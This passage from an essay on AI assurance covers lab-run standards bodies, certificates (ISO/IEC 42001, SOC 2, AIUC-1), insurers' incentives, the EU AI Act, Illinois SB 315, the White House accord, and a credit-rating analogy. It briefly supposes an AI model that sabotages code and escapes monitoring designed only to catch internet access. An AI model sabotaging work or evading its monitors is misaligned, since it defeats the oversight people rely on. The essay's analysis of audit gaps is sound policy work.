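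The people who know enough also change jobs. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives labs' incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and is one of the auditing paper's 48 authors, has moved to OpenAI. Because of these moves, a reader who finds the same view in a law, an implementation guide and an audit proposal should check whether the same few people contributed to all three. The moves all came after the work, so they aren't evidence that anyone slanted it to please a future employer.

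The expertise argument supports involving labs in drafting, but not giving them the last word. Officials who wrote a biological threshold without consulting anyone who had tested a model for biological risk would probably write a bad one. But biologists, security officials and insurers can find weapons work that a threshold has missed without knowing how to train a model. The EU's drafters relied heavily on labs' existing practices and still asked for something that several labs had not done, which suggests that outsiders can use the labs' knowledge without simply adopting their conclusions.

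### A standards body run by the labs

In July 2026 the heads of three labs had competing plans for an institution to oversee the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries, companies and standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Industry would fund it, the federal government would oversee it, and its voluntary pre-release reviews could later become a condition of market access.

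Hassabis's version advanced furthest, but without the federal oversight. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported on 14 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been in talks, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the next day that the companies were working on the body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they would go ahead on their own and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

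The labs had wanted government involvement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the earlier plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the labs would be copying FINRA without its federal oversight.

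As 李 describes the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing safety commitments, and establish qualifications for auditors. The last two jobs combine awkwardly, because the labs' own promises would become the standard and a body the labs founded would decide who is qualified to check their compliance. A lab could then truthfully report that a qualified auditor had found it compliant with the industry standard. Under SB 53, it could also cite that standard when describing how it follows industry consensus.

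Such a body would still have advantages. With a common standard, a lab could no longer choose the criteria that suit its own model, and buyers could compare results. The founders would also be rivals, so each would have good reason to object to a rule that favoured another. They would have less reason to object to a rule that was too lenient on all of them, since it would save them all money.

Much therefore depends on who runs the authority and whether they can overrule its founders. The people under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI foundation's board and advises the US government's AI testing centre. The organisers had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. Barnes would bring direct experience of testing labs' models, but METR would then evaluate labs against standards that its own founder had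 helped to set.

The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members want more testing than the government's centre can afford. That extra testing would be the most useful thing the authority could do for independent evidence, provided that its testers could publish failures. The authority's powers are also unclear. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She mentioned mandatory fixes and channels for telling others about failed checks.

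A White House accord with AI companies, released on 29 September, has the same gap. It calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the omission is real. The labs' own authority may be the first body to set these rules.

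### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Schellman also issued one of the best-known certificates in the field, which Anthropic announced in January 2025. It certifies Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. To meet the standard, a company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign people to deal with them, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

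None of this sets a limit on what a model may do. The early OpenAI variant described earlier refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's hazardous requests. In a similar case, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the company had a procedure for handling outside testers' findings, who decided on the fix, and whether anyone confirmed that it worked. A company could do all of this well or badly regardless of how dangerous the early model was.

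The certificate still gives a buyer some reason to trust a lab's system cards more, because a lab that records its failures and follows them up will probably produce more reliable test results than one that doesn't. But like accreditation, it is evidence about the source and can't replace a test of the model. Certificates of this type normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Anthropic has released several generations of models since January 2025, and an auditor can confirm that the management system still meets the standard without examining any of them.

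The certifier's accreditor in this case is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. ANAB assesses certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

Sensiba, another certifier, notes that ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, whereas ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the final international rules on what a certifier of AI management systems should know, until July 2025. Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate between those dates. This doesn't make the certificate invalid, since the general rules already applied.

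The layers can be summarised as arrows, as before:

```
customer → Anthropic's certificate → Schellman's audit → Anthropic's procedures and records
Schellman's competence → ANAB's assessment
```

Both lines end with someone examining something directly, so this is neither a loop nor an unchecked chain. But no one in either line examines the model.

### SOC 2 and the suppliers it leaves out

Business customers more often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes it under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), after examining the company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.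 The result is technically an opinion, not a certificate, and the firm can list the controls that failed.

Suppose the hospital buys a patient-messaging agent from a small company, which builds it on a lab's model and runs it on another firm's cloud. The company can have its auditor examine those suppliers' controls too. More commonly, it uses the "carve-out" method, which excludes them. The report then names the suppliers and lists the controls the company assumes they have, but the auditor has not tested those controls.

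A careful reader can ask for each supplier's own SOC 2 report, but the lab's report may in turn exclude the cloud firm, and later reports may have similar exclusions. Even if every report is accurate, the hospital may hold only the first, which gives it a clean opinion on the messaging company's passwords and backups but an untested assumption about nearly everything that makes the product an AI system. Anyone who reads the report can at least see that assumption, which isn't true of most unchecked chains.

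Collecting every report would not solve the whole problem. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a workplace mental-health chatbot made of parts from different suppliers. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a response suited to a crisis. The employee's moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Each part may have done what its supplier promised, so an audit of any one part could find nothing wrong.

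### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), requires someone to test the product. It belongs to AIUC, the company with two of the 48 authors. Schellman describes AIUC as a business that offers certification, auditing and insurance. People from Anthropic founded AIUC, which developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

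Fieldguide (2026), whose AI agents help accountants with audits, described AIUC-1 when it received a certificate in May. AIUC-1 turns several existing documents into requirements: ISO/IEC 42001, the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and a list of common security weaknesses from the non-profit OWASP. Testers then test the agent on thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and retest its behaviour at least every quarter.

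Only the scenarios add evidence. If an agent reveals a patient's records to a tester posing as a relative, the failure is visible however good the paperwork is. Real incidents are also a better source of questions than the developer's imagination, because they include mistakes that some developer did not foresee.

Quarterly retesting is frequent for certification, but an AI model can be replaced in less than a quarter. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, three weeks short of a full quarter. If an agent's developer switched to a new model at a random point between two quarterly tests, customers would use an untested combination of agent and model for six or seven weeks on average. Requiring a new test whenever the model changes would close that gap, at some cost to the developer.

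The roles around the testing are less separate than those for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC owns the standard, accredits the auditors who apply it and sells insurance connected with it. Certified companies can also help shape the rules. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had one of its AI systems certified and announced that it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help develop the standard. People who use a standard often know where it is impractical, but their employers have a reason to keep it easy to pass.

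In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai calls it a promising step, and she is probably right as far as evidence is concerned. An accountant who examines access controls and a tester who attacks the agent are likely to miss different things, so passing both reviews is stronger evidence than passing two by similar auditors.

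A buyer still needs to know which earlier work each certificate or report relies on. Fieldguide announced that its AIUC-1 certificate "builds on" its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report. Reusing sound work may be sensible, but it means that the three credentials could represent fewer than three full examinations.

### Does an insurer's own money help?

The main attraction of tying certification to insurance is that an insurer that will have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find them first. We can estimate how strong that reason is using the purchasing officer's hypothetical test. Of every 1,000 systems, 300 are unsafe, and the test fails 210 of those.

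Suppose an insurer uses the test to screen 1,000 agents, and each unsafe agent has a 5% chance per year of causing a $1 million claim. By turning away the agents that fail, the insurer avoids about $10.5 million in expected claims, or $10,500 for each agent tested, but it also loses the business of 35 safe agents that fail. It would be willing to pay several thousand dollars per agent for careful testing, and it would want the testers to be strict.

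Now suppose the danger is a disaster costing $1 billion, the sort of event SB 53 calls catastrophic. Each unsafe agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in a given year, and the policy pays at most $10 million. The same screening saves the insurer $21 per agent tested. If the agents that failed also stayed out of use, the screening would save society $2,100 per agent tested. The insurer has no financial reason to spend close to that much, because others bear 99% of the loss.

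Insurers therefore have a real incentive to check for frequent, moderate harms such as leaked records and bad refunds, but only a weak one to check for the severe risks that labs' thresholds address. Claims for ordinary losses arrive every month from customers who have no interest in making the certificate look good, so they give insurers fully independent evidence to compare with the test results. Engineered pandemics have no claims history, so an insurer would have to rely on evaluators and labs like everyone else.

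Even for ordinary harms, it matters whose money is at risk. A company that certifies agents and also arranges their insurance earns fees for both services and loses business when an agent fails. If it carries a large share of the claims, certifying an agent too leniently can cost it far more than the fees. If it transfers most of the risk to other insurers, its incentives are closer to those of any certifier paid by its client. A buyer who is reassured by the insurance should ask which company would pay a claim, up to what limit, and whether that company commissioned its own tests or accepted the certificate.

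## What do laws and regulators take from other parties?

An insurer that accepts a weak certificate may have to pay for its mistake. A regulator rarely does, but unlike insurers and customers, it can compel a company to hand over evidence. Even so, most AI laws let the regulator start from someone else's conclusion. How much it takes on trust then depends on whether it can examine the evidence for that conclusion, and whether it is required to.

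| Regime | What the authority accepts | Who produces it | Can it look behind this? | Must it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk systems | A declaration of conformity | The provider | Yes | Only with reason to suspect a risk |
| EU, some biometric systems and regulated products | A certificate | An outside assessor the provider pays | Yes | Only with reason to suspect a risk |
| EU, general-purpose models | Safety frameworks and model reports | The lab | Yes, by testing the model | No |
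| Illinois SB 315 | A redacted audit report | An auditor the lab hires | In part | No |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and summaries | The lab | Through legal action | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledges | The companies | The accord adds no power to do so | No |

### Europe's presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or serve as safety components in medical devices. Much of the wording is general, such as the requirement that a system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail for providers, the companies that put systems on the market.

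Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system that meets a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can rebut this presumption of conformity, but they have to find the fault themselves. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of each standard, and the presumption applies only if the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

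The Commission is independent of the providers, but it reviews the text of a standard. If the standard prescribes a poor way of measuring accuracy and the Commission misses the problem, every provider that follows it will make the same error, and the law will presume that their systems are accurate enough.

Article 42 adds two narrower presumptions. If a provider trained and tested a system on data reflecting the setting where people will use it, the law presumes that the data meet the Act's requirement to suit that setting. If a system has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, the law presumes that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The first presumption may rest on little more than the provider's description of its data, while the second relies on another assessor's earlier examination.

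Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own systems and sign a declaration, and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws, which often involves a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose to assess its own system instead of using a notified body. Other providers of biometric systems must use one.

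When a notified body does assess a biometric system, it can examine the training and test data. Annex VII also requires it to run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. But tests scored against a faulty answer key can look satisfactory, so they may not trigger this duty.

Once a system is on sale, the authorities can demand its documentation and, in some circumstances, its source code. They must evaluate the system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. An accident or a complaint might give them one, but well-kept documentation probably won't.

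### Late standards and fixed deadlines

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, before most of the standards were ready. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

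According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to let companies have the standards before the requirements applied. But legislators dropped a mechanism that would have tied the dates to the standards. The deadlines now apply whether or not the standards are ready, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to catch up by shortening their procedure. They normally put a draft out for comment, in a stage called the enquiry, and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary arrangement that lets them skip the vote if the enquiry goes well and address the comments in the next version. A provider could therefore gain a presumption of conformity by following a text that experts have already objected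 to. The Commission's review would be the main protection against a serious flaw.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a provider organises and controls its work, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, so even a provider that follows it perfectly gets no presumption that a particular system is accurate or secure.

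Standards on those subjects are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage that month and is listed for publication in January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, reports that the responsible committee has 18 published standards and 35 under development.

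If some standards are still missing in December 2027, companies that make recruitment software will assess themselves against the Act's general wording, without an agreed method. Companies that make biometric systems will have to go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor, because there will be no complete set of standards to apply. With a complete set, they might have been able to assess themselves.

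### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The labs' most capable models fall under a different part of the Act, which requires labs to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Until a harmonised standard covers this work, a lab can rely on the code of practice to show that it complies, though the code carries no presumption of conformity. A lab that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

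Labs that signed the code's safety chapter send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They also commit to having independent external evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to another that the lab has already shown to be safe, or the lab searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the lab is the first to judge whether they apply.

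The AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on these documents. Article 92 allows it to do so to assess compliance when the lab's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can require access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate it. Those experts would be unusual among outside evaluators because the lab would neither choose nor pay them.

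The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a lab's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

But the AI Office never has to test a model, even after an alert from the scientists. If it rarely does, its knowledge of most models will come from the labs and the evaluators they hired. Occasional unannounced tests would also improve what it knows about the models it doesn't test, because spot checks make labs' own reports more accurate.

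### What Illinois auditors will examine

US states have mostly relied on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires labs to publish much the same documents as California's SB 53, and neither law requires an audit. Illinois added an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require large labs to have independent annual audits.

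LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications and how proprietary information would be protected. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

From 1 January 2028, a lab must hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audit covers all of Section 10 of the Act, so the auditor must check whether the lab published a safety framework on ten listed subjects, followed it and reviewed it at least once a year. The audit also covers the reports the lab publishes with new models and the summaries it sends the state about risks from using models internally.

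Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could make the audit more thorough than it first appears. To check such a statement, an auditor has to compare it with the evidence behind it, as METR did with Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2". The Act exempts a lab's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so an auditor would find it easier to report a falsehood than unhelpful wording.

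The lab must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can restrict copying and note-taking, and can make the auditor read documents on its premises. The Act doesn't mention access to the models, and whether auditors are entitled to it will stay unclear until the question comes up. An auditor could argue that testing a model is reasonably necessary to check a claim about it, but a lab could reply that "materials" means documents.

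To keep auditors independent, the Act bars the lab and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the audit's results. The lab still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a consulting firm that earns money by installing a lab's products for clients could audit that lab.

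Competence is harder to secure. Illinois law requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of leading models, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins (2026), in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, is less pessimistic but expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

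The required contents of the audit report are one of the law's best features. The auditor must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, from which a hospital's purchasing officer could learn whether the auditor reran any tests or only read about them. The report must also list the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest, explain any material deviations from the requirements and assess the lab's internal controls in detail.

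Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may see much more than the officials who enforce the law. The attorney general might obtain the full report in a lawsuit, and the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. But the attorney general needs some reason to suspect a violation before suing, and the redactions may hide that reason.

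Illinois officials must review the incident reports that labs send them. The Act doesn't impose a similar duty to review the audit reports.

### Compliance and adequacy

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is accurate, but the auditor mainly verifies that the lab complied with the Act and its own framework. Compliance does not show that the framework would keep a dangerous model from causing harm.

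Suppose a lab's framework promises stronger safeguards once a model can guide novices through 80% of the steps in a test of weapons work. A new model reaches 70%, and the lab releases it with ordinary safeguards. A compliance auditor would check whether the lab ran the test as promised, recorded the score correctly and had the right person approve the release. If it did, the lab complied. An auditor judging adequacy would ask why the lab chose 80%. If novices could find the remaining steps in a textbook, a model that reaches 70% might already be dangerous, and the lab would have complied with a threshold that was too high.

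The Illinois Act leaves that second question almost entirely to the lab. A framework has to describe how the lab defines its thresholds and reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but the lab does both. The Act calls for auditors who find deviations to recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but it doesn't call for them to recommend a lower threshold. The state can fine a lab for breaking its own framework, but not for having a lenient one that covers all ten subjects. A lab can also loosen its framework and remain compliant if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

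This gives labs a reason to promise less, because each specific promise is one more they could break. Public criticism and the requirement to explain changes discourage this, but neither carries a fine.

A clean compliance audit is still some evidence of adequacy, since a lab careful enough to follow its framework is more likely to have written a sound one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the purchasing officer is 70% confident that a framework is adequate, and that 90% of labs with adequate frameworks and 75% of those with inadequate ones get clean audits. A clean audit raises the officer's confidence to only about 74%. A review of the framework itself that approved 90% of adequate frameworks and 30% of inadequate ones would raise it to about 88%.

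An excellent framework also protects nobody if the lab ignores it. A regulator therefore needs to know both whether the framework is adequate and whether the lab follows it, and it could require the same auditor to address the two questions separately. The EU comes closer to this. Its law obliges labs to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can decide that a lab's thresholds don't meet that obligation, so a lab can't satisfy EU law merely by following its own framework.

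### Bills about who may verify

Three other state bills concern auditors and verifiers. In California, SB 813 deals with standards for private verifiers and AB 1405 deals with a public register of AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 concerns independent verification organisations.

In its early form, SB 813 would have allowed the state's attorney general to designate private verifiers to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. If a verifier wrongly certified a dangerous model, an injured person might find it harder to win compensation, so the state would need to know how the verifier tests models as well as who runs it. Developers would also have a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

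The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would have let the public report misconduct. A register is weaker than accreditation, because enrolling doesn't show that an auditor is competent. It could still become useful as complaints accumulate. If three customers reported that the same auditor had approved tests that never took place, the agency could see a pattern that no single customer could.

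### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

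The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) treats it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws, and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start".

The outside auditor has a narrow task. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third layer, which calls for independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a lab designed its monitoring to catch only attempts to reach the internet, an auditor could confirm that it works as intended even though it would miss a model that sabotages code. The signatories also agreed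 to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies may write the criteria for their own audits.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set the first deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and will aim to have a board committee review compliance with the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

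Companies will choose auditors up to a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls under audit. An audit that reruns a sample of a lab's tests takes several months, but a board committee that meets by the end of January may have had an auditor for only one. The first compliance reviews will therefore probably rely mostly on what the companies' own teams report.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's proposals for federal law have a similar problem, because their most important requirements, including third-party audits, have unstated prerequisites.

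The accord doesn't define a qualified or independent auditor. Desai illustrates the problem with a hypothetical firm that helps design a lab's controls and then assesses them under a narrow scope. The lab would have kept its pledge, and a customer might mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Another lab could keep the same pledge with a much more rigorous assessment. The signatories could partly fill the gap by voluntarily adopting the Illinois rules on financial interests and on disclosing methods, which they will probably have to follow from 2028.

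In Illinois, the state agency can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that labs may follow instead of undergoing the state's audit. To qualify, the federal document must require third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A voluntary pledge doesn't appear to meet that condition.

The federal government examines some models itself. Latham & Watkins notes that Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of new models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day window during which a submitted model stays in a high-security environment. Most of the other arrangements lack this kind of direct examination, but outsiders can't tell what it covers while the rules are secret. Fortune also reports a worry that customers will turn to "government-approved" closed models because the framework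 doesn't explicitly include open ones. Those customers would be relying on an approval without knowing its requirements.

### Are regulators right to rely on others?

Regulators' best argument for relying on other parties is that expertise is as scarce for them as it is for hospitals and other buyers. But requiring audits doesn't by itself produce auditors, and Illinois has given firms about 18 months to train them. If firms don't, labs will choose among a few whose staff have often worked with or for those labs.

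Governments also know things that private experts don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points to the US government's access to classified intelligence, which no company can replicate. An official with secret knowledge of weapons programmes may recognise a dangerous answer that a lab's biologists would consider harmless. The expertise argument therefore supports more government testing for weapons risks, with private auditors left to check whether labs followed their procedures.

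Speed is a weaker argument for relying on other parties. Lawmakers can't rewrite a statute every time a lab replaces its model, so it makes sense for them to leave technical details to standards and frameworks. But CEN and CENELEC's standards were late too, and labs can change their frameworks quickly partly because nobody outside has to approve the changes. A regulator could keep this flexibility by letting labs revise their frameworks freely and reviewing important revisions afterwards.

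Regulators can also say that they rely on others only until something goes wrong, when they can use stronger powers of their own. That argument is reasonable if labs expect regulators to use those powers and the penalties matter. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than the smallest covered lab earns in a day, though a lab might fear the publicity more than the fine. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company of that size is at least €15 million, and the AI Office can also order a lab to restrict or withdraw its model.

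Regulators that hold powers in reserve also need a warning to know when to use them. Accidents, whistleblowers and customer complaints can provide one for frequent harms, but the first clear warning of a rare catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. Rather than wait for a warning, regulators could test a few randomly chosen models each year, regardless of their paperwork. This would cost far less than testing every model. It would also keep some officials in practice, which matters because an authority that has accepted private conclusions for years may no longer have anyone who can question them.

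## What happened when financial rules relied on credit ratings?

By 2007, US financial regulators had relied on credit ratings for more than seventy years. A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Ratings from three companies helped determine which bonds banks, insurers and pension funds could buy, and how much capital they had to hold against losses. The usual scale runs from AAA, for the safest bonds, down to D, for those in default, and BBB- and above count as investment grade.

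### How ratings became part of the law

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroads, and he and his competitors sold manuals of ratings to investors. An investor who disagreed with a rating could ignore it. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* recounts how that changed for banks in 1936. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, prohibited banks from buying "speculative investment securities" and used "recognized rating manuals" to identify them. A bank could no longer buy a BB bond even if its own analysts thought the bond was safe.

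In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to set capital requirements for securities brokers. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone willing to pay, so it accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The first three were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The SEC admitted four more over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three. Coffee (2011) points out in *Ratings Reform* that the SEC never officially defined the term. Its staff asked whether professional users already regarded an agency as credible, which made it hard for a new agency to qualify.

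Later rules made ratings matter more to banks. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes a 2001 rule on the capital banks had to hold against mortgage bonds. The rule required five times as much capital for BBB bonds as for AAA or AA bonds, and ten times as much for BB bonds. A high rating therefore saved a bank money even if nobody there believed it. The Mercatus Center puts the requirement for AAA and AA bonds at 1.6% of their value, so a bank with $100 million of these mortgage bonds needed $1.6 million of capital if they were rated AAA, $8 million if they were rated BBB and $16 million if they were rated BB.

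In the early 1970s, the agencies stopped charging investors and started charging the companies that issue bonds. This arrangement, called issuer pays, is the credit-rating version of auditee pays. It allows rating shopping, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and hires the one that offers the best grade.

### From a house loan to a AAA bond

A mortgage lender in 2006 often sold its loans to an investment bank, which put thousands of them into a pool. The bank sold bonds, called residential mortgage-backed securities, that paid investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. It divided the bonds into layers called tranches. The bottom tranche took the first losses, and the top one lost nothing until those below it were worthless, so a pool of risky loans could support some fairly safe bonds. Coffee reports that from 2001 to 2007 the AAA tranche made up 82.4% of the average deal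 in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit.

The lower tranches were harder to sell. Banks bought BBB tranches from many deals, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches, most of them rated AAA. This was a type of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The argument for the high ratings was that bonds from different deals were unlikely to fail together.

An example with invented figures shows how fragile this was. Suppose a BBB tranche absorbs a pool's losses between 5% and 8%. If every pool loses 5%, all the BBB bonds pay in full, but if every pool loses 8%, they are all worthless, and so is every tranche of a CDO made from them, including the AAA one. An error of three percentage points in the forecast of mortgage losses could therefore wipe out the CDO while the AAA tranches of the original deals took no losses.

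To rate the mortgage bonds, the agencies put the seller's data about the loans into a model. To rate the CDO, they relied mainly on the ratings of the bonds inside it, and seldom went back to the loans. Drawn with arrows as before, the chain looks like this:

```
bank's capital requirement → CDO's rating → mortgage bonds' ratings
mortgage bonds' ratings → seller's loan data → lender's files
lender's files → what borrowers and appraisers told the lender
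```

Although the agencies described themselves as "an umpire in the market", they did not review individual mortgages or check that the loans were what the sellers said they were, according to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Coffee considers this failure to verify facts unique among financial gatekeepers. Checking had also become harder as the share of subprime loans with little or no documentation rose, from 28.5% in 2001 to 50.8% in 2006 in figures he cites.

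The agencies inflated ratings by departing from their own models as well as by relying on bad data. Coffee cites John Griffin and Dragon Tang's study of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agencies often used their judgment to adjust the size of the AAA tranche, and 84% of the adjustments made it larger. Only 1.3% of the AAA tranches met the agency's own default standard for that grade, although most of the others met the standard for AA.

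### The loans that Clayton rejected

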